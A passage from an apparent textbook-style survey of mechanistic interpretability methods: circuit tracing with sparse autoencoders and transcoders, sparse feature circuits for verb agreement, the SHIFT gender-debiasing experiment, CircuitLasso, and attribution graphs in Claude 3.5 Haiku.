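According to He and colleagues, the dictionaries contain every type of feature that earlier probing studies had found, but not necessarily a feature for every square. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) cites a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. He and colleagues' dictionaries also had technical problems. About 75% of their features were never active, and in late MLP layers nearly 128 could be active at once, which is not sparse for a 128-dimensional output.

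### Splitting a result into contributions

The trace starts from a logit, a feature or an attention score. It finds the earlier features that contributed most, then does the same for each of those. This works because the residual stream is a sum. With a dictionary for every output, the input to any module is approximately:

x ≈ Σ cₖdₖ

Here dₖ is the direction of feature k, cₖ is its activation, and the sum covers the features of all earlier modules. The normalisation step isn't linear, so He and colleagues fix its scale at the value from the ordinary run.

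The value path is the simplest part. Let A be the attention weight that a head gives to an earlier position, W_V and W_O its value and output matrices, and e the encoder direction that detects the later feature. Feature k at the earlier position then contributes:

A × cₖ × (e · W_O W_V dₖ)

If A stays fixed, these terms add up exactly to the later feature's input, apart from constants and whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct.

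The attention score needs pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key. Feature k at the query's position and feature l at the key's position contribute:

cₖ × cₗ × (W_Q dₖ · W_K dₗ)

For a head in layer 1 that attends to the opponent's moves, the largest terms came from features and position embeddings that indicate which player made each move. But the attention weights depend on the scores at all positions, so explaining one score doesn't fully explain where the head attends.

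The MLP forces an approximation. Its neurons are non-linear, so their outputs don't split into one part per feature. He and colleagues write a neuron's output as u × σ(u), where u is its total input. For ReLU, σ(u) is 1 when u is positive and 0 otherwise. They then treat σ(u) as a constant, which gives:

e · W_out (σ(W_in x) ⊙ W_in cₖdₖ)

W_in and W_out are the MLP's input and output matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. With ReLU, the formula amounts to the feature's activation times the gradient, so it can miss the same effects as attribution patching. Suppose other features give a neuron an input of 2, and one feature subtracts 3, turning the neuron off. If the neuron would have lowered a later feature, the subtraction prevents that, but the formula gives the subtraction a contribution of 0.

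OR gates cause a similar problem. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) equals 1 when a or b is 1. The neuron is then off, so the formula assigns all the credit to the constant 1 and none to the inputs. He and colleagues suspect this happened with one feature in layer 4, where most of the credit went to bias terms.

They compared the approximation with direct patching, which removes one feature from the MLP's input and reruns only that layer. For each of 180 MLP features, they listed the five largest contributors according to each method. The average overlap between the two lists was 0.68, which is about the value when they share four of their five features.

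### A circuit for six squares

He and colleagues picked a game at random and traced the most active feature in layer 2's attention output at move 8. White had just played at b-4 and flipped the black disc at c-3. The feature represents the state of six squares, and its three largest contributors, all from the layer 1 MLP, cover them between them:

| Contributor | Position | Meaning at that move | Meaning at move 8 | Layer 2 head |
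|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 179 | Move 6 (White) | d-2 is mine | d-2 is mine | 5 |
| Feature 755 | Move 7 (Black) | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are mine | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are the opponent's | 2 |
| Feature 379 | Move 8 (White) | c-3 and d-4 are mine | c-3 and d-4 are mine | 5 |

Head 5 seems to collect information from the player's own moves and head 2 from the opponent's, which would explain how "mine" at move 7 becomes "the opponent's" at move 8.

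The next step back in the trace shows how the model detects that c-3 has changed colour. The three main contributors to feature 379 come from layer 0's attention output and represent the discs played at moves 6, 7 and 8, which lie on one diagonal in the order white, black, white. He and colleagues conclude that the layer 1 MLP works as an AND gate that detects the flip. The trace is better evidence for the inputs than for the gate, because three inputs can all contribute to a sum without all being necessary. Removing each in turn would test whether they are.

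The three contributors in the table account for only a small part of the layer 2 feature's activation. He and colleagues report that most of the rest comes from features with the same or similar meanings. They don't claim that the circuit applies to other games.

### Cost and unnatural activations

Full patching, which patches n earlier features and lets the whole model respond, takes n full runs. The method of He et al. needs only about n runs of the module under study. They estimate that direct patching takes the same amount of compute, so their method saves compute only compared with full patching.

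He and colleagues also claim that the method avoids unnatural activations, because it leaves those from the normal run unchanged. But this means it can't show what the model does without a feature. For example, a trace of the name-completion circuit would not reveal that the backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. They present the method as an efficient alternative to ablating features and don't claim that it is overwhelmingly better.

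### How transcoders remove the MLP approximation

A sparse autoencoder describes an MLP's output but not how the layer computes it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the layer with a transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input:

- Features: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- Output: TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec
- Loss: ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

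Feature i has an encoder direction eᵢ, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream. To find how much it contributes to a feature in a later layer with encoder direction e′:

1. The later feature's activation is ReLU(e′ · x′ + b′), where x′ is the input to its layer. While the feature is active, ReLU changes nothing and the activation is simply e′ · x′ + b′.
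2. Since x′ is the sum of all earlier outputs, the earlier MLP's share is e′ · MLP(x).
3. Substituting the transcoder gives e′ · TC(x) = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · e′), plus a constant.
4. Feature i therefore contributes zᵢ × (dᵢ · e′).

If zᵢ is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 2. On another prompt zᵢ may be 0, so the contribution is 0, but the dot product stays the same because it depends only on the weights. In the Othello method, by contrast, the connection through an MLP changes with each input because different neurons are active.

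The same calculation works through an attention head if e′ is first multiplied by the attention weight and the transpose of W_O W_V. It can also extend back to the token embeddings. For one feature in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the strongest tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", so the feature probably detects Eastern European surnames. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as He, also added transcoders to the method so that it no longer needs the MLP approximation.

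Dunefsky and colleagues treat the normalisation scale and attention patterns as fixed, which limits what their method can trace. In the name-completion circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend, so a trace with fixed attention would miss their main effect.

### The greater-than task with transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues applied the method to year comparisons in GPT-2 small, using all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". The trace from one prompt led to MLP 10 and from there through head 9.1, as in the circuit found by hand. The three transcoder features in layer 10 whose activations varied most across the prompts each respond to a range of start years and raise the logits of the years that follow.

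Analyzing the weights alone gave a similar result. Through head 9.1, the strongest connections to these features came from layer 0 features that detect two-digit numbers. That is unlikely to be chance, since only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked both by how much they varied across the prompts, kept the top k and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder had a higher probability difference than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance. Adding the 24th feature, which raises the logits of all years about equally, sharply lowered the probability difference. They also plotted the results without that feature.

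The transcoder seems to give a shorter description of the layer, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the harmful feature was removed after the result was known. Setting units to zero may also hurt neurons more than features, because a sparse feature is usually zero anyway. Even the full transcoder performed worse than the original model, and keeping a few of its features tests the transcoder, not the MLP layer it replaced.

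### Whether the original layer works the same way

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from a replacement model first of all explains the replacement. Suppose two inputs to a layer, a and b, are always equal in the training data, and the layer outputs a. A transcoder that outputs b would match the layer perfectly on that data. When both inputs are 3, the contribution formula assigns 3 to b and 0 to a. Setting b to 0 changes the transcoder's output to 0 but leaves the original layer's output at 3. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises this concern about transcoders in general.

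Comparing the layer's Jacobian with the transcoder's can reveal such mismatches. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, the layer's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured a similarity of only about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of it came from features that closely matched a single MLP neuron, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. This is a serious problem for contributions computed from transcoder weights, although a Jacobian describes only small changes and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions. A possible remedy, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), is to train transcoders to match the layer's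 derivatives as well as its outputs.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity between the known vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher for a transcoder than for a sparse autoencoder. But a transcoder assumes this sparse form, and an ordinary MLP may not have it.

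Dunefsky and colleagues tested their method by guessing what nine features in GPT-2 small respond to, using the circuits but not the text. They count five guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One of the mostly successful guesses was about a feature that responds to "caught". In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" but only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. The model with transcoders lost much of the distinction between the two uses of the word, so a circuit traced through it can't fully explain that distinction.

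Adding the error term back doesn't solve the problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this makes the substituted model behave identically to the original, but only on the given input. In the example with a and b, the explanation is wrong even though the error is already 0.

A contribution therefore needs two checks on the original model. The first removes an earlier feature from the real MLP's input and tests whether the output changes as the transcoder predicts, which would expose the mistake about a and b. The second subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the real MLP's output, lets the later layers recompute, and measures the logits. This shows whether the model uses what the feature adds, but not whether the MLP produced it the way the transcoder does.

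## Feature circuits for verb agreement and for a gender shortcut

A circuit traced through transcoders may describe the transcoders better than it describes the original model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by leaving the model's own layers in place. The method rewrites each activation as a sum of dictionary features plus an error term, then estimates how much each feature and error term affects the output. The paper tests the method on verb agreement and uses it to remove a gender shortcut from a classifier.

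### Features and error terms as nodes

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation x into:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its activation, b is a constant and ε is the error term. Marks and colleagues do this for the output of every attention and MLP layer and for the residual stream after each layer. Every feature and error term at every token position becomes a node in the graph.

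With ε included, the sum equals x exactly, so the model behaves as before. Without it, the graph would describe a model that performs worse. The dictionaries for Pythia-70M captured 83–99% of the variance in the activations, but replacing the residual stream after a single layer with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.24–0.58. If an error node has a large effect, the model is using something there that the features don't capture. In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues noted that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better autoencoders. But an error node is a whole vector with no description, so a circuit that relies on many of them remains partly unexplained.

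Suppose the clean prompt is "The teacher", the corrupted prompt is "The teachers", and the measure m is log P("are") − log P("is"). The search works as follows:

1. Run both prompts and store the activation of every node.
2. Estimate the effect of patching each node into the clean run with integrated gradients, averaging over ten points between its two values.
3. Average the effects over many prompt pairs, and keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, is larger than a threshold.
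4. Estimate the effect of the edges between nodes, and apply a second threshold to those.

For an edge from node u to a later node d, the estimate is:

effect ≈ ∇_d m × ∇ᵤd × (u_corrupted − u_clean)

The gradient ∇ᵤd measures only the direct influence of u on d, with every node between them held fixed. For example, suppose u is a feature for singular nouns that falls from 2 to 0 when "teacher" becomes "teachers". If the average gradient of m with respect to u is −0.4, u's effect on m is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, a shift towards "are". Suppose d is a later feature that promotes "is", with ∇_d m = −0.5 and ∇ᵤd = 0.4. The effect of the edge from u to d is −0.5 × 0.4 × (0 − 2) = 0.4, so half of u's effect passes through d.

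Marks and colleagues treat ε as a constant when they compute the features' gradients. Otherwise, since ε is whatever the reconstruction misses, any change to a feature would change the reconstruction and ε by equal and opposite amounts. The total would stay the same, and every feature would have a gradient of zero.

This procedure assumes matching prompts built from a template. For ordinary text, where positions don't correspond across examples, the paper sums a feature's effects over all positions, so each feature appears only once in the circuit. If there is no corrupted prompt, the paper estimates the effect of setting each node to zero.

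### Verb agreement with features and neurons

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 26. They trained their own autoencoders for Pythia and used a public set called Gemma Scope for Gemma. The model had to choose the right verb form in four kinds of sentence, and the two prompts in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural:

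| Structure | Example prompt | Right form | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | have | has |

They measured faithfulness on new prompts, with mean ablation for every node outside the circuit. They left the first third of the model out of this test because nodes there tend to respond to specific words, and the new prompts used different words. For comparison, they ran the same search with neurons as the nodes:

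| Measure | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature circuit that recovers most of the performance | About 100 nodes | About 500 nodes |
| Neuron circuit that recovers half of the performance | About 1,500 neurons | About 50,000 neurons |
| Feature nodes to ablate to eliminate the performance | A few | A few |
| Neurons to ablate to eliminate the performance | Hundreds | Thousands |

A feature circuit therefore recovers far more of the behaviour than a neuron circuit of the same size. The last two rows come from a completeness test that removes the whole circuit and measures what the rest of the model can still do. The feature circuits pass this test even when all the error terms stay in place, so the error terms alone can't do the task.

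The comparison still favours features in some ways, because one error node can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP layers did moderate damage. Removing the ones for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. These results fit the quality of the dictionaries, since replacing one attention output with its reconstruction raised Pythia's loss by at most 0.05, and replacing one MLP output raised it by at most 0.15. The residual stream also carries everything from earlier layers, so an error there affects all later computation.

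The neuron baseline is also weaker than its name suggests. Marks and colleagues count any entry of an activation vector as a neuron, even in the residual stream, where no non-linearity gives individual entries a special role. Later work on neuron circuits has challenged the claim that features give much smaller circuits on this task.

### A circuit for agreement across a relative clause

In "The girls that the teacher sees", the next verb must agree with "girls", although "teacher" is closer. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until Pythia's had 86 nodes. It works roughly like this:

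1. At "girls", features in the early layers detect a plural noun.
2. At "that", other features detect the start of a relative clause.
3. At "sees", features detect the end of the clause, and attention brings the number of the subject to this position.
4. Features in the last layers raise the probability of plural verbs such as "have".

A simpler, parallel pathway goes directly from the features that detect a plural subject to features that promote plural verbs in general, without using the clause's boundaries.

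Gemma's circuit has 223 nodes and works the same way, but it also has features that carry the subject's number forward from token to token. These features stay active throughout a plural noun phrase and switch off only for singular phrases inside it, such as "the teacher".

In both models, this circuit shares more than 85% of its features with the one for prepositional phrases. The models therefore seem to treat "near the cars" and "that the managers like" as similar kinds of interruption. The circuit overlaps less with those for the other two structures, in which nothing separates the subject from its verb.

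Both of these small circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the description covers about a fifth of the performance. The description also depends on the researchers' feature labels, which the faithfulness score doesn't test. As a partial check, Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable Pythia's features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The features most important for agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, random features 52.8 and the most important neurons 30.2. The raters often described features by topic and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns", so the score for the agreement features may be too low.

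### Removing a gender shortcut from a classifier

A more practical test is whether someone can use the labels to fix a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. In their training set every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly and the classifier learned to rely on it. They then tried to correct the classifier without any data that would reveal the mistake. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

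The classifier is a single linear layer on top of the language model's activations, averaged over all the tokens in the biography. To correct it, Marks and colleagues used a procedure called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming:

1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on the biased training set.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, using the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
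3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. As an optional last step, retrain the linear layer on the same biased data while those features stay at zero.

The researchers removed 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's. One feature they removed from Pythia responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". One they kept responds to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

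The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set, in per cent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 means that it no longer relies on gender. "Worst" is the accuracy for whichever of the four groups does worst:

| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
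| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
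| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, SHIFT nearly matches a classifier trained on balanced data, although it uses no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Retraining matters most for Gemma, where removing the features also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions. Retraining restored that ability without bringing back the bias, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data.

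Two of the baselines had an unfair advantage because they used the balanced data to select the features or neurons most responsible for the gender shortcut. They removed as many as SHIFT did. In Pythia, the features a person chose worked at least as well as the automatic choice. In Gemma, the automatic choice did somewhat better than SHIFT before retraining. Removing neurons worked poorly because the neurons that carry gender also help predict profession. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT in which a person inspects neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them.

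The concept bottleneck is a stronger baseline. Its classifier's only inputs are a biography's similarities to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". On Gemma, it beat the version of SHIFT without retraining but scored about five points below the version with retraining.

Gemma's starting point depends partly on how the layer was chosen. Many layers did equally well on the biased data, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the one where the original classifier generalised worst, which left the most room for improvement.

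### What SHIFT tests that faithfulness does not

A perfectly faithful circuit for the biased classifier would reproduce its bias, and its faithfulness score wouldn't show whether anyone could remove that bias. SHIFT works only if the inspector labels the features roughly correctly. If the inspector had mistaken nursing features for gender features, removing them would have lowered profession accuracy. The test also includes male nurses and female professors, who were absent from both the training data and the circuit search. Removing random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features matters.

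However, SHIFT uses only the circuit's nodes. A ranked list of features would have been enough, so the result is not evidence that the edges are right.

The task may also be too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler method that removes gender-related words from the biased training data and trains a classifier directly on the token embeddings. This classifier reached 92.7% on the balanced data, compared with 89% for one trained on balanced data. The method worked less well with Pythia's embeddings, so these figures come from a different model and aren't directly comparable with those for SHIFT. But they show that the task doesn't require a dictionary of features, or even most of the language model.

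Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues argue that SHIFT doesn't require this, because an inspector can notice an unexpected feature in the circuit. Their experiment doesn't test this advantage properly, because they built the gender shortcut themselves. A better test would use a shortcut that the inspector doesn't know about and that no short list of words could remove.

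### Circuits for automatically discovered behaviours

Marks and colleagues also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance. They took passages of web text in which Pythia-70M confidently predicted the right next token, grouped them by similarities in the model's internal state, and found a circuit for each group, producing thousands of circuits. Some groups that looked like one behaviour involved several mechanisms. In one, the model continues numbered lists, such as instructions that have reached "Step 4". Its circuit combines general features for counting upwards with narrower features that recognise a specific repeated pattern. In another, the model predicts "to" in two ways, either directly after a word like "asked" or after the object of a verb, as in "would like Britain to".

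This supports Rai and colleagues' finding that one dataset can contain several mechanisms, although the evidence is a few hand-labelled examples. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these groups and circuits as an open problem.

### In-context learning in Gemma-1 2B

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it answers "slow". Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for the features behind this in Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. The original method didn't work on these prompts, so they made several changes:

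- **Token types.** They combined each feature's effects over all tokens with the same role, such as the arrows or the outputs, but kept different roles apart as separate nodes.
- **Loss.** They measured the loss on every example pair except the first. With only the last pair, features that help with the task often appeared harmful on the other pairs, perhaps because copying mechanisms matter more for predicting the last one.
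- **Ablation.** They set features to zero instead of their mean, because that suits sparse features better.
- **Layers.** They searched only layers 10–17 of the model's 18. In early layers the estimated effects matched the true effects poorly, and most features there concern individual tokens, not the task.

They also used transcoders for the MLP layers. Two kinds of feature seem to matter most in the resulting circuits. Task-detection features respond when the text has just completed an instance of the task, and 96.8% of their activation falls on output tokens such as "cold". Task-execution features respond just before the answer, with 89.8% of their activation on the arrows. In ordinary text, a task-execution feature for antonyms responds to "and" in "hot and cold".

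Kharlapenko and colleagues first found the task-execution features differently, by decomposing "task vectors". A task vector is the average activation at the arrows, and Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) had shown that adding it to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. An autoencoder splits such a vector into more than ten features, most of them irrelevant. To find the useful ones, Kharlapenko and colleagues adjusted the features' coefficients by gradient descent to lower the loss on prompts without examples, with a penalty for using many features. This typically removed 50–80% of the features while keeping the vector's effect. Most of the remaining features improved one task, or a few closely related ones, when added individually.

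An optimisation like this could select features that produce the right answer but aren't part of the normal mechanism. The circuit search helps check for this because it measures effects on ordinary prompts with examples, and it also gave high scores to task-execution features. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the task-detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed. The matching task-execution features became much less active on most tasks, but the link was weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a verb into its "-ing" form. This supports a connection from detection to execution, but because attention was fixed, the test can't show whether the detection features also affect where the model attends.

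Circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6. To test whether the circuits were specific to a task, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness dropped to 0.3, then measured the effect on the other tasks. Only closely related tasks, such as different translation tasks, also got worse. But they had to remove several hundred nodes to degrade a task, compared with a few for verb agreement. The model may have many features that can serve the same function, and the researchers often saw several competing detection and execution features for one task. The circuits also start more than halfway through the model, so they don't explain how the earlier layers recognise that "cold" is the opposite of "hot".

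### Sparse regression instead of interventions

Even with gradient estimates, finding a feature circuit takes repeated forward and backward passes through the model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace these with a regression on recorded activations. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each text and averages each feature's activation over the tokens. It then predicts the features in a later layer from those in an earlier one by minimising:

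‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ Σ|A|

Zᵢ and Zⱼ hold the activations of the earlier and later features across all the texts, and each entry of A is the weight of one possible edge. As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty pushes most weights to or near zero, and the larger ones become the edges of the circuit.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits, using the model's ordinary components as nodes. The error is the number of edges that a method wrongly adds or misses:

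| Method | Average error | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 edges | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 edges | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 edges | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso is three times as fast as EAP-IG and about as accurate, but neither is very accurate on the 16 synthetic tasks. The true circuits for these tasks average 3.3 edges, so an empty circuit would have an average error of 3.3. CircuitLasso's average error is about 2.35 and EAP-IG's is 2.2. On average, CircuitLasso finds 40% of the true edges and EAP-IG finds 49%.

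Yin and colleagues then repeated the Bias in Bios experiment and added a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. These are the results with retraining:

| Model | SHIFT: time | Profession | Worst group | CircuitLasso: time | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 356 s | 93.1% | 89.0% | 62 s | 94.2% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 477 s | 94.2% | 92.4% | 73 s | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,056 s | 96.0% | 90.3% | 125 s | 96.9% | 91.5% |

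The accuracy is similar, and CircuitLasso takes between a sixth and an eighth of the time. But these times exclude the human inspection of 41–71 features per model, which could easily take longer than the computation. CircuitLasso also has a simpler job in this test, because it predicts the profession from the features of a single layer. This amounts to training a sparse linear classifier, so there is no circuit across layers to check. Yin and colleagues therefore present the experiment as a demonstration of usefulness and not as a test of multilayer circuits.

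Regression's main weakness is that it finds features that vary together, whether or not one affects the other. For example, Yin and colleagues used a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to find a circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit connects a feature for hunger and thirst in one layer to a feature for words ending in "-self" in the next. They attribute this connection to coincidences in the dataset, which contains sentences such as "He said that himself was hungry", and caution against reading the weights as exact causal effects.

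They ablated features in the original model, and on these sentences their circuits were about as faithful as those from Marks and colleagues' method. But they ablated edges only inside the regression, which can't show whether the model has the same connections. Removing the hunger feature from GPT-2 small and checking whether the "-self" feature changes would test the edge between them directly.

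## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The feature circuits described so far come from open models, and most of them average over many prompts. In March 2025, Anthropic published circuits from its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, each for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it. The method extends the transcoder method of Dunefsky and colleagues by using a different kind of transcoder and including error terms as nodes. It produces an attribution graph, which contains the features active on one prompt and their direct linear effects on each other and on the output.

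### Cross-layer transcoders

A feature in an ordinary transcoder adds to the output of one MLP layer. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. For layer ℓ:

- Features: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)
- Estimated MLP output: ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, for k = 1, …, ℓ
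- Loss: Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. In the loss, y_ℓ is the real output of the MLP layer, ‖dᵢ‖ is the combined length of feature i's decoder directions, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate.

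The cross-layer transcoder shortens the graphs because models often repeat the same information from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in layer 1. For a capital-city analogy like this, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

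However, a shorter path may misdescribe the model. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and they then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this reinforcement. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph reaches the right answer through steps the model doesn't use.

Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model. The largest of these has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and an error of 11.5%.

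### Making one prompt linear

A replacement model uses the transcoder's estimates in place of every MLP output. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were passages of ordinary text that the original continued correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions. Errors build up across layers because earlier reconstructions distort the input to each later layer of the transcoder.

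To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more accurate version, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation scales.
2. Write each MLP output as the sum of the transcoder's features and an error term for whatever they miss.
3. Freeze the error terms, attention patterns and normalisation scales at their recorded values.

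The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives the same output as the original model on this prompt, so the matching outputs are not evidence that the two models work the same way.

Freezing makes the input to each feature a linear function of the earlier features' activations. As in the method of Dunefsky and colleagues, the direct effect of a source on a target is the source's activation times a weight. Here the weight sums every path between them that runs only through the residual stream and frozen attention heads. If a feature receives 3 from one source, 1.5 from another and −1 from an error node, its total input is 3.5, and it is active if that exceeds its threshold. The weight can differ between prompts because the heads can attend to different positions.

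### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose feature F supplies 60% of the input to an output node, feature G supplies the other 40%, and F also supplies half of G's input. F's total influence on the output is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The calculation ignores signs, so two paths that cancel each other both count as influential.

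The default pruning settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence remaining in the pruned graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500.

A person then labels the remaining features, using the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, and groups those with similar roles into supernodes. Grouping is necessary because single features are often too narrow. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method covered all the cases they wanted to describe. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce this manual work. In their case studies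 of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the whole association. The graph contains both kinds of route:

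- Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "Austin".
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also promote "Austin".
- A shortcut leads from Dallas to "Austin" without the Texas step.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original Haiku by setting the activations of one group of features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features that promote capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

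The researchers then traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the suppression results because it confirms a specific prediction, whereas almost any damage to the model could make "Austin" less likely. Causal abstraction relies on such swaps. The result shows that features for the state can determine the answer, but not how much Haiku normally relies on them and how much on the shortcut.

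The changes were also large. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change an answer, and they suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The interventions made features negative, which never happens in a normal run, so they pushed the model outside its usual range. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes took even stronger activations.

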